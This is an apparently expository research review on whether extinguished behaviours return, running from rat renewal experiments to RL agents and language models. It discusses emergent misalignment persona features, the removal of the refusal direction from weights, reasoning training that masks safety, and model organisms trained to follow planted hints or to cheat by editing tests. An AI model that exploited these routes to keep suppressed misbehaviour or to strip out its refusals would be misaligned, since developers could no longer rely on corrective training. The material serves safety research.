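Renewal is the return of a response outside the context where it was extinguished. In the most common design, ABA renewal, an animal learns the response in context A, loses it in context B and then returns to A. André and Manahan-Vaughan rewarded rats for running to the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze, then changed the sights and smells around the maze and stopped the reward. Once the rats were choosing between the arms at random, the experimenters restored the original surroundings. *Context-dependent extinction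 learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rats then chose the previously rewarded arm about twice as often as at the end of extinction, even though it still gave no reward. In rats given a drug that alters learning in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, the increase was only about 45%.

Relapse after treatment for drug use can follow the same pattern. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a review, compares ABA experiments to patients' return to the places where they used to take the drug.

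In reinstatement, an extinguished response returns after the animal experiences the outcome again without the signal. Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth taught rats to fear a signal by pairing it with a shock, then extinguished the fear by giving the signal alone. After they gave the rats a few shocks without the signal, the rats feared the signal again.

In rapid reacquisition, the experimenter resumes the original training and the animal relearns the response faster than it first learned it. Rabbits typically show this after learning to close an eyelid at a tone and then losing the response. It resembles the relearning advantage, but the comparison is weaker because a rabbit in its second round of training also knows the apparatus and the procedure.

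Another form of relapse is resurgence, which Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, define as the return of an extinguished response when a newer, rewarded alternative starts to earn less reward. A coding agent that has learned to repair functions instead of editing tests would be in this position if it met several bugs in a row that it couldn't repair.

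Rescorla also tested for the old association more directly. He trained rats to earn one food with one action and a different food with another, extinguished both actions, and then made one of the foods repellent by pairing it with illness. When the rats performed the actions again, they did less of the one that had earned the repellent food. Evidently they still remembered after extinction which action had produced which food.

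In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton concludes from such experiments that extinction does not destroy the original learning. The animal stores new learning beside the old, so the signal, like an ambiguous word, has two meanings. A later review, *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), extends this to operant behaviour and adds that the new learning shows mainly in the context where the animal acquired it. According to the review, extinction doesn't depend "substantially" on erasure, so some erasure may occur, but extinction mostly masks the response.

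### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an influential mathematical model of conditioning. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which is what the animal expects. λ is the strength the outcome supports, which is 0 when the outcome doesn't occur. α and β are the learning rates for the cue and the outcome.

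With a single cue, this is the same calculation as the one-step Q-learning update. If a tone has a strength of 10 and αβ is 0.1, fifty trials without the food reduce it to 0.05. The Q-learning agent ended this process early by switching to the safe action, but an animal in a Pavlovian experiment can't, because the experimenter decides when the tone sounds.

The rule therefore predicts that extinction is unlearning. Once the tone's strength is near 0, returning to the old context should not bring responses back, but it does. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this the main weakness of the model and of many others like it.

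However, the prediction changes if the context counts as a cue. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) make this point in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*. Suppose the tone and both contexts start at 0, all three learn at the same rate, and the food supports a strength of 10. In context A, the tone and the context rise together until each has 5. In context B, they fall together until their total is 0:

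| Stage | Tone | Context A | Context B | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training in A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| First trial in B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| End of extinction in B | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| First trial back in A | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |

Context B has become a safety signal with negative strength, which keeps the tone from losing more than half of its own strength. When the context changes back to A, three quarters of the original response returns. Extinction has therefore partly removed the association and partly masked it.

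Paskewitz and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery by letting the negative strength decay with time. If context B's −2.5 fades to −1 over a break, the tone in B predicts 1.5 and the response returns. This account also predicts less spontaneous recovery when extinction and the test take place in different contexts. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this prediction.

Simple unlearning can thus produce some renewal if the learner attributes the missing food partly to the context. But much of the animal research suggests that contexts often indicate which of the signal's two meanings applies, without having a positive or negative strength of their own.

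### A separate state for each context

Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007) point out in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* that temporal-difference methods, the reinforcement learning family that includes Q-learning, have the same difficulty because they also treat extinction as the unlearning of value. In their alternative, the agent also learns which situation it is in. When the cues no longer match any situation it knows, it adds a new situation with its own action values.

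Suppose the agent from the shortcut example learned in context A that the shortcut is worth 10 and the safe action 6. In context B, the shortcut gives no reward. If the agent treats B as a new state, it can learn that the shortcut is worth 0 there without changing its value of 10 in A. When the agent returns to A, it takes the shortcut immediately. This is worse for the developers than extinction in a single state, which lowered the shortcut's value to 5.90, below the safe action's 6.

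The starting values of the new state affect how the response extinguishes. Redish and colleagues set them to 0 or a fixed positive number, so the agent entered context B without its old preference. When Walther and colleagues ran this model in a T-maze, some simulated agents never extinguished the response, and the others abandoned it at the first unrewarded trial. Animals, by contrast, usually carry a response into the new context and lose it gradually.

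Blackwell and Doya (2023), in *Enhancing reinforcement learning models by including direct and indirect pathways improves performance*, describe a model called TD2Q that compares the current cues with the average cues of each state it has stored. If even the closest state is too different, the model creates a new state and copies the closest state's values into it. TD2Q also keeps two tables of values, one that promotes actions and one that inhibits them, to imitate two groups of neurons in the brain's reward system.

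The model was tested on a simulated rodent task. The agent had to go to a central port, poke its nose into the left port when it heard a 6 kHz tone, and return to the start for a reward. It had eight possible actions, including grooming and wandering. The agent first completed 200 trials in context A, where 90% of correct responses were rewarded. It then heard the same tone in context B and again in context A, both times without reward.

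Ten agents with two tables behaved much like ten agents with one. Both groups took about 20 trials in context B to halve their responses. When they returned to context A, they poked left for the first few blocks of ten trials as though extinction had never happened. Without copying, the agents did not respond in context B at all, even when the new values started at 1 instead of 0.

The gradual decline is weak evidence for the model, because Blackwell and Doya chose the discount factor to match the speed of extinction in rodents. Renewal is also close to inevitable in the model, because it receives the context as a label and the programmers wrote the rule that gives a new context its own values.

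### Deep Q-learning agents with replay memory

Walther and colleagues tested whether renewal would appear without such a label. They simulated a small robot in a T-maze that saw its surroundings as a strip of 30 coloured pixels. A neural network with four hidden layers took this image and estimated the value of each move. The lights were red in context A and white in context B, and the agent received no other sign that the context had changed.

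The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the end of either arm and lost 1 for each step. It earned another 10 for the left arm during training in A, but not during extinction in B or the final test in A. Each of these phases lasted 300 trials. The agent took a random action 30% of the time.

Like many deep Q-learning agents, these had a replay memory. It stored each experience as what the agent saw, what it did, what it saw next and the reward. At every step, the agent trained on a random batch of stored experiences. Normal agents could store 5,000 experiences, while others could store only 150, to imitate animals with a damaged hippocampus. When the memory was full, new experiences replaced the oldest ones.

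The normal agents kept turning left for about 50 trials in context B and then slowly lost the preference. When the red light came back, they chose the left arm 59% more often at the start of the test than at the end of extinction. The memory-impaired agents learned the task equally well but extinguished faster and showed no renewal, choosing the left arm 14% less often at the start of the test.

A second task reversed the roles of reward and punishment. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a zone where it lost 20 points, and after about 100 trials it avoided the zone roughly 80% of the time. In context B the zone was harmless, and the agent learned to cut through it. Back in context A, where the zone was now also harmless, the agent began avoiding it again. This renewal was clear in averages over 1,000 agents, and the memory-impaired agents again showed none. Avoidance learned from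 a penalty can therefore depend on context, just as a rewarded action can.

The training data explain this result. During extinction, the normal agent's memory still contained trials in which turning left under a red light had earned the large reward, and new trials in which turning left under a white light had not. The network could fit both only by treating the two lights differently. At the end of the first phase, its deeper layers hardly distinguished red from white, but by the end of extinction they represented the two contexts as separate clusters. The impaired agent learned only from recent trials, so what it learned during extinction overwrote what it had learned before.

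Walther and colleagues also varied the agents' memory size and exploration rate, with 20 runs for each combination. Renewal was strongest when agents stored more than 4,000 experiences and took 25% to 35% of their actions at random. Agents that explored little kept following their old path during extinction, so they never lost the response that renewal would have brought back. Renewal was weaker when the test took place under a third light instead of the original red, and it weakened further the less the new light resembled red.

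This is a fairly unusual way for an old behaviour to survive, since the agent keeps rehearsing the original reward throughout extinction. The result also doesn't show that the impaired agents had lost the behaviour completely, because Walther and colleagues did not retrain them to see whether they would relearn it faster than new agents.

### Separate internal maps

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, repeated the experiment in a more detailed maze and examined the network more closely. The agent moved between 238 positions and saw 80-by-20-pixel images. It earned 20 points for reaching a spot in the left arm and lost 1 point for each step that didn't reach it. It trained for 200 trials under white light, went through 200 unrewarded trials under blue light, and then returned to white light, still without reward.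 They ran this procedure 20 times.

The agents again showed renewal, followed by a slow decline, while agents that stayed under white light throughout showed no renewal. In a variant where the right arm was rewarded under blue light and the left arm was rewarded again under white, the agents went back to the left arm as soon as the white light returned.

In the hidden layers, some neurons responded mainly when the agent was near a particular place, much like the "place cells" in the hippocampus. Only about 6% of them did so in both contexts. The pattern of activity across the maze changed when the light turned blue and largely returned when it turned white again. Neuroscientists call this change global remapping, and Kappel and Cheng conclude that it is the mechanism behind renewal.

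Two of their own results complicate that conclusion. When they varied the two lights from identical to fully distinct, the agents formed clearly separate maps only above about 40% of the maximum difference, but renewal appeared at much lower levels. Kappel and Cheng attribute this to their measure of similarity, which can miss large differences in a few neurons. When they limited replay to the last five trials, the agents still formed partly separate maps with fully distinct lights but showed no renewal at any level of difference, so separate maps may help but evidently aren't sufficient.

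Probably no single neuron switches the old behaviour on. About a third of the neurons in the first layer responded to the context alone. The second layer contained only four such neurons in all 20 runs, and the third and fourth layers had none. Even when Kappel and Cheng supplied the context as a separate input, the network mixed it with information about position.

### Agents that keep an earlier goal

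In these experiments the old behaviour no longer earned reward. Developers may instead retrain an agent on a new goal unrelated to the old one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied what such agents do in unfamiliar situations.

Brown and Young used a policy-gradient method to train agents to reach an object in randomly generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and 96 others trained on one goal for three million steps and then on another for three million more. They tested each of the 108 agents in 276 environments, each with two different objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts.

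Training did not specify how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, and used the scores to predict about 90% of the clear preferences they had held back when fitting the scores.

The retrained agents still pursued features of their first goal. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and was then retrained to reach a red cross. Compared with an agent that had only learned to reach the red cross, it had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. The pattern held across the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

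Brown and Young explain their results with a model that resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises both until their sum reaches a fixed level, which is about 1.4 in their fitted model. If all features were equally easy to learn and started at 0, the values would be:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
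|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Red diamond only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.4 |

The agent in the last row already values red when it encounters the red cross, so it needs to learn less about crosses. On these numbers, it would prefer its old goal to its new one. The real agents followed the first part of this pattern. Agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and the cross shape much less, than agents trained only on the red cross. In reality, some features are easier to learn than others, and the cross was the easiest.

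Brown and Young also fitted the model to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87% for one that was given both goals but not their order. Including an agent's history therefore improved the predictions considerably, though little of the improvement came from the order of events.

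The second stage removed the blue diamond but never discouraged agents from pursuing it, which makes the persistence less surprising. The model's equations imply that the old goal would lose value if developers left it in the maze as a worthless distractor, but Brown and Young's main analysis of persistence excludes agents trained with distractors. They used one small network design and trained each agent only once, though the many combinations of goals partly make up for this.

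### Where the comparison with language models fails

Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in a language model because a model's weights, unlike an animal's brain, stay fixed between sessions until someone trains it again. A model left unused for a year gives the same answers to the same prompts. If it behaves differently because the prompt now contains a later date, that is closer to renewal.

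Memory is another difference between the maze experiments and GRPO. In the mazes, extinguished behaviour returned only in agents that kept replaying their old rewards. GRPO normally learns from newly sampled attempts and then discards them, which is more like the impaired agents' training. Dubiński and colleagues nevertheless found that malicious answers came back in prompts with coding cues, even after further training on harmless conversations alone. If language models behaved exactly like the impaired agents, we would not expect this renewal.

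Brown and Young's results suggest a possible reason. Their agents' training method had no long-term replay either, but the old goal survived because later training didn't contradict it. Training on harmless conversations may likewise leave a model's behaviour on code mostly unchanged, particularly since a language model has learned to tell code from conversation long before this training starts. The maze agents, by contrast, began with random weights and learned to separate the two lights only when the rewards differed between them. This explanation is speculative, and telling contexts apart isn't always enough to produce renewal, since some agents had separate maps but showed none.

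A language model's context also differs from a red light shown to a rat, because it is text, like the model's instructions, and can suggest what to do. If a coding agent edits tests again after a prompt that hints at cheating, it may be following the hint, so the result would provide little evidence about what survived its training. A fairer test of renewal would restore incidental features of the original training, such as the file layout or the wording of the task, without mentioning tests.

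Even then, developers would have to guess which features matter. Kappel and Cheng could gradually turn one light into another and find the point where the old response came back. Nobody has a similar scale for prompts, so a difference between evaluation and real use that seems trivial to developers might be large enough for the network to treat it as a new context.

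## What does training against a behaviour change inside the network?

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Training can stop a behaviour by changing the weights that produced it, or by changing other weights so that the usual inputs no longer trigger it. In the second case, the weights that produced the behaviour stay in the network, as they did in the maze agents that showed renewal.

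Nobody knows exactly which weights make a language model edit tests. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem with their artificial grammar, a small language whose rules they knew completely.

### A language with half its rules deleted

Every sentence in the language starts as a symbol called the root. The root turns into a pair of symbols, each of these turns into another pair, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. There are 24 symbols at each level, and each can turn into any of six pairs, called synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so a program can work backwards from a valid sentence to the rules that produced it. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sentences.

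Luo and colleagues first trained a network with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in these sentences. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol, which left about 340 million sentences, and continued training on those. They did not specifically penalise the deleted rules, which became rarer only as the permitted ones became more likely.

In the generation probe, Luo and colleagues let the network write sentences and counted how often these used a deleted rule. The representation probe measured how the network processed text it read. They took a sentence with only permitted rules, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, and compared the two sentences' activations just before the last token. The swap should make no difference to the prediction, so a similarity near 1 means the network still treats the two pairs as equivalent. Similarly, an English model might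 have stopped writing "automobile" entirely but still process it in the same way as "car".

Before fine-tuning, half the rules in the network's sentences were ones the experimenters would later delete. This share fell to nearly zero early in fine-tuning, first for the rules that produce individual tokens and last for the root. The similarity stayed near 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps.

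The network could also still use the deleted rules to make predictions. When a sentence used deleted rules earlier on but its last token followed permitted ones, the network's predictions stayed close to the best possible long after it had stopped generating text that followed the deleted rules. The predictions got worse at about the time the similarity fell.

### Why the two changes take different times

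Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a common method that rescales each update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate η. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they push it up and down at random, most of the movement cancels out and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance D is therefore

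t = D/η for a steady push

t = (D/η)² for random pushes

Suppose a behaviour stops once a steady push has moved the weights by 0.01, and the representation breaks down once random movement reaches 0.1. These distances are invented, but they show what happens when developers halve the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Steps until the behaviour stops | Steps until the representation breaks down |
|---|---|---|
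| 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 4,000,000 |

Halving the rate doubles the first of the two times and quadruples the second, so the behaviour stays masked for almost 4 million steps instead of 1 million.

Both formulas held in the experiment across three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to forgetting was inversely proportional to its square. These results fit an explanation in which the training data steadily push the deleted rules out of the output, while random variation between batches slowly damages the representations.

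Another test supports this explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the training so that it stopped pushing a token's probability down once the token was about 3,000 times less likely than the top choice. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the behaviour did not cause the decay.

Routine training settings also affected whether the representations behind the behaviour survived. Pulling the weights towards their original values left suppression unchanged, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations throughout the run. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could destroy them sooner. Two teams could therefore train against the same behaviour and see the same outputs, even though only one had removed the representations.

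Lower-level rules disappeared first, which is harder to explain. With three permitted pairs per symbol, each level took about 1.7 times as long to suppress as the one below it. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high-level rule affects the next token through several intermediate choices, and that the effects of these choices partly average out, which weakens the training signal. Their simplified theory justifies this only for the lowest level, although the formula fits all four levels.

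### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues tested whether the network could recover the deleted rules by retraining it on the full grammar from various points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of those used at a given level, close to the original 50%. For comparison, they trained a network from random weights.

When retraining began after suppression but before the representations decayed, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. The advantage was greater at higher levels and shrank as fine-tuning went on. Once the representations were gone, the network relearned only the root rules faster than the new network learned them.

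The lowest level was an exception throughout, because the fine-tuned network always took longer than a new network to learn its rules. These rules only specify which tokens can be neighbours, so a new network learns them within very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression. A simple behaviour can therefore take longer to recover from suppression than to learn from scratch, so slow relearning alone doesn't prove that the behaviour was removed. Relearning also slowed at every level as fine-tuning continued, even while the representations were still intact, apparently because the deleted rules kept becoming less likely.

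These relearning times come from a single run, and the comparison favours the fine-tuned network because it already knew half the grammar, while the new network had to learn all of it. A fairer comparison would use a network trained only on the permitted rules.

Encountering deleted rules also did not bring the old behaviour back, even though the network's representations were intact. Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sentence from the full grammar, where about half the rules were deleted ones, and it completed the sentence almost entirely with permitted rules. It could still interpret the deleted rules and relearn most of them quickly, but it had little tendency to use them.

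### French after English-only training

In a second experiment, which included the fairer comparison, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter network on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before step 100.

To test whether the network still represented French, researchers compared its activations for coherent sentences with its activations for the same sentences with the words shuffled. A network that has lost the language should represent both in much the same way. For French, the two sets of activations began to converge only after about step 100.

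When training resumed on both languages, the network from step 100 recovered French almost immediately. Networks from step 1,000 onwards took much longer, almost as long as one that had seen only English. French was therefore masked at step 100 but largely removed by step 1,000. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently remove a whole language if it continues long enough.

The interval between suppression and removal was much shorter here than in the artificial grammar, and it may be hard to detect in larger models. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, they saw separate timescales for suppression and removal only in some cases.

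These experiments all used supervised training, so applying the results to reward training is an inference. GRPO's updates are noisy too, because they depend on a few sampled attempts, and this noise could slowly damage representations in the same way. But a coding agent that reliably repairs bugs provides little training signal for GRPO, so the agent might almost stop changing and keep an old tendency to edit tests for longer.

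According to its title, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning preserves circuits, the groups of components that together perform a computation, better than supervised fine-tuning does. If reinforcement learning does preserve them better, using reward to suppress a behaviour may be more likely to mask it than using supervised fine-tuning.

### Earlier work on wrappers and toxic neurons

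Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities rather than removing them. Further training on a task that needed a wrapped capability revived it within a few steps. The early phase of the grammar experiment fits this description well. In the later phase, the underlying representations also decayed, which a wrapper alone doesn't explain.

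Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is closer to reward training. DPO learns from pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a reference model.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" (Lee et al., 2024) examines how direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. Each neuron in part of the model adds its own fixed vector to a running state that passes from layer to layer, in proportion to how active the neuron is. Some of these vectors make insults and swearing more likely. After DPO, the average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors had barely changed.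 Small adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the running state so that the neurons adding those vectors were less active.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by 10. This made the neurons easier to activate, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. They suspect that DPO's changes were small and widespread because of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The pull towards the original weights in the grammar experiment had a similar effect, although it restricts the weights directly, while the KL penalty restricts the outputs.

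*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Setting only the toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, with the highest figure in GPT-2. Most of the reduction came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of these shifts pushed away from toxicity, and the rest pushed towards it.

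The experiment with the seven neurons still shows that the model kept the ability to produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked mainly by reducing the activity of those neurons. Making a toxic component ten times stronger could restore toxicity even if most of the training's effect came from changes elsewhere.

### A behaviour that returned while the edit stayed in place

In GPT-2, the weights behind a behaviour remained even though the behaviour had become rarer. A behaviour can also return while the weight change that suppressed it is still in place, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*).

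Activation steering changes behaviour by strengthening or weakening a direction in a model's activations. To find the direction for refusal, researchers can average the activations on prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it answers, and subtract one average from the other. Glass and colleagues then edited the weights to weaken or remove this direction. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix of weights that writes to the model's running state, full removal is

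W′ = W − dd^T W

For example, if d is (1, 0) and a layer would have written (3, 4), it now writes (0, 4). A separate edit strengthened a direction for brevity to make answers shorter.

After the edits, Glass and colleagues trained the models in one of two ways. One was SFT on general instructions, of which about 0.1% were examples of refusal. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model scores the answers. The table gives averages over the five models:

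| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After the edit and SFT | 61% | 68.6 |
| After the edit and RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

Averaged across the models, SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, while RLHF undid only 2%. The brevity edit lasted better under SFT on average, though its effect disappeared in one model. The instructions contained few examples that contradicted that edit.

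Glass and colleagues tested whether training had reversed the edits by measuring how far the weights' strength along the edited direction had moved back to its original value. A score of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means a full return. The mean over all 20 runs was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02, even where refusal had almost completely recovered. Training changed the weights along this direction more than along random directions, but the changes were nearly at right angles to those that would have undone the edit.

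The model refused most harmful requests even though the edit was still in place, so a developer who inspected only the weights might have wrongly concluded that it still complied with them. Inspection can confirm that an edit is still present, but another part of the network may now produce the behaviour that the edit removed. The same problem would arise if the developers had edited out a tendency to rewrite tests.

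Glass and colleagues did not identify what replaced the old route. The models may have reactivated another refusal mechanism they already had, or learned a new one from the few refusals in the data. Comparing these models with ones that had never learned to refuse would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The contrast between SFT and RLHF is suggestive, but the two used different data and settings, so Glass and colleagues do not compare them formally. One likely reason for the contrast is that SFT supplies written refusals, whereas RLHF can reinforce a refusal only when the model produces one, which the models rarely did after the edit.

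### OpenAI's misaligned persona feature

Corrective training can also work by making an internal feature less active. Training on insecure code can lead to malice in other contexts, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' models, and researchers call such cases "emergent misalignment". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

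The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after misaligned training. They then added each one to the model's activations to test its effect, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

The most influential feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from villains and other morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers. Subtracting it almost eliminated those answers in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in one trained on bad legal advice.

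The feature probably predates the misaligned training, since Wang and colleagues found it with an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this more directly, because it identifies persona directions before any misaligned training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models.

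When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong advice or writing insecure code, it became broadly misaligned, the same effect that supervised training had. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after 30 steps of training on 120 examples of secure code. OpenAI attributes this to suppression of a persona feature.

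The misalignment can be gone even if the feature remains, since the original GPT-4o also has the feature and normally behaves well. But if the corrected model is easier to misalign than the original, it has not lost everything the bad training added. Malicious answers returned in Dubiński and colleagues' models, which gives reason to doubt that correction removes all of it.

The speed of the correction may also be partly an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. But after the researchers evened out superficial differences in the training data, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

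Training directly against such features has had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two earlier attempts. In one, a penalty on misalignment features had stopped working by the second pass through the training data. In the other, the network came to represent the unwanted trait along different directions. The paper's own method blocks the persona directions completely, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass.

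But steering away from a persona can backfire. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that steering a Qwen2.5 model away from a misalignment persona while training it on bad medical advice made the misalignment spread more widely. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the trait is gone, because the trait may also depend on other directions.

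### Reasoning training can mask refusals

Training can also mask behaviours that developers want to keep. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) investigated why models often become less safe when they learn to reason at length. They studied two small models trained on long worked solutions, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, each model gave harmful responses 29% of the time.

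The best of three safety prompts reduced this to 1% in both models, showing that they could still refuse. But the prompt also cut their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 11 percentage points. Li and colleagues suspected that the reasoning training had strengthened mechanisms that crowded out refusal.

To test this, they estimated each neuron's importance from the size of its weights and the strength of its input. They then removed neurons in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety examples. This clearly reduced harmful responses, while removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk on the same work, Yisen Wang (2025) concludes that this kind of training masks safety without erasing it.

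The evidence for masking is good but has two weaknesses. First, the selection deliberately spared neurons that matter for safety examples, and those examples came from AdvBench, which was also one of the two tests. Harmful responses fell on the other test too, so this overlap can't fully explain the drop. Second, Li and colleagues say that models of this type are not built on safety-trained models, so the refusals that returned may have come from the original training text or the worked solutions rather than from safety training that the reasoning had masked.

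Li and colleagues' remedy, SafeReAct, trains small adapters in a few layers to move the model's activations on harmful requests towards those of the version without the reasoning neurons, while keeping its activations on ordinary problems close to the unaltered model's. They report that this made four reasoning models much safer without reducing their reasoning performance, and that it also worked on a medical model.

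*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

Steering along the old direction still affected the retrained network, so the risky training had not destroyed everything that supported honest answers. But steering may have done more than restore those answers, because the model then scored higher on a separate honesty test than it had before the risky training. Steering also eliminated at most about half of the misaligned answers. The rest could reflect either real damage or good behaviour that this direction doesn't restore.

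## Which training methods suppress a behaviour, and does the effect survive further training?

Developers rarely know exactly what a treatment has changed inside a network, so they judge it mostly by how the model behaves afterwards. They should also check how it behaves after more training, because developers and users often train a model further. In their paper for NeurIPS 2026, He and colleagues apply three criteria to each treatment: how rare the fault is immediately afterwards, how rare it stays after further training, and how well the model still does ordinary tasks.

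### A fault with a trigger and a fault without one

Their hint-following model cheats only when the prompt contains a hint. They trained it on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and added a hint at a wrong answer to 80% of them. The hint might be a line of grading code, a metadata field, a system note or a claim that a Stanford professor has given the answer. In the training examples, the written reasoning starts normally, mentions the hint partway through, and ends with the hinted answer.

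The exploit rate is the share of questions the model gets right without a hint but switches to the planted answer with one.

The other model organism has a broad trigger. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it misbehaved in ordinary conversation, for instance by suggesting expired medication to a bored user. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

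When a fault has a narrow trigger, developers can build training data around that trigger. For the hint-following model, He and colleagues used 1,000 new questions with hints, paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The broad fault has no narrow trigger, so they used 500 general requests for advice, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

SFT trained the model on these good answers. With GRPO, the model wrote its own answers to the same prompts. The hint-following model earned +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. For the broad fault, the reward was the judge's score.

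Harmful retraining then reused the data that had created the fault, while benign retraining used 6,000 maths and coding problems with worked solutions.

### When GRPO has nothing to learn from

GRPO scores an answer as (r − μ) / σ, where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the rewards are equal, as in the earlier group of four failed attempts, the numerator and denominator are both 0. Software then either discards the group or adds a tiny number to σ, so the reward produces no update, whether all the answers were honest or all of them cheated.

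Suppose a model cheats on a prompt with probability p and GRPO samples g answers. The answers are all cheats with probability p^g and all honest with probability (1 − p)^g, so the group contains a mixture with probability

1 − p^g − (1 − p)^g

| Chance of cheating on each answer | Mixed groups, 4 answers | Mixed groups, 8 answers | Mixed groups, 24 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
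| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 92% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 21% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p. GRPO therefore has difficulty starting to suppress a behaviour that the model almost always shows, and it stops suppressing a rare behaviour long before the probability reaches zero.

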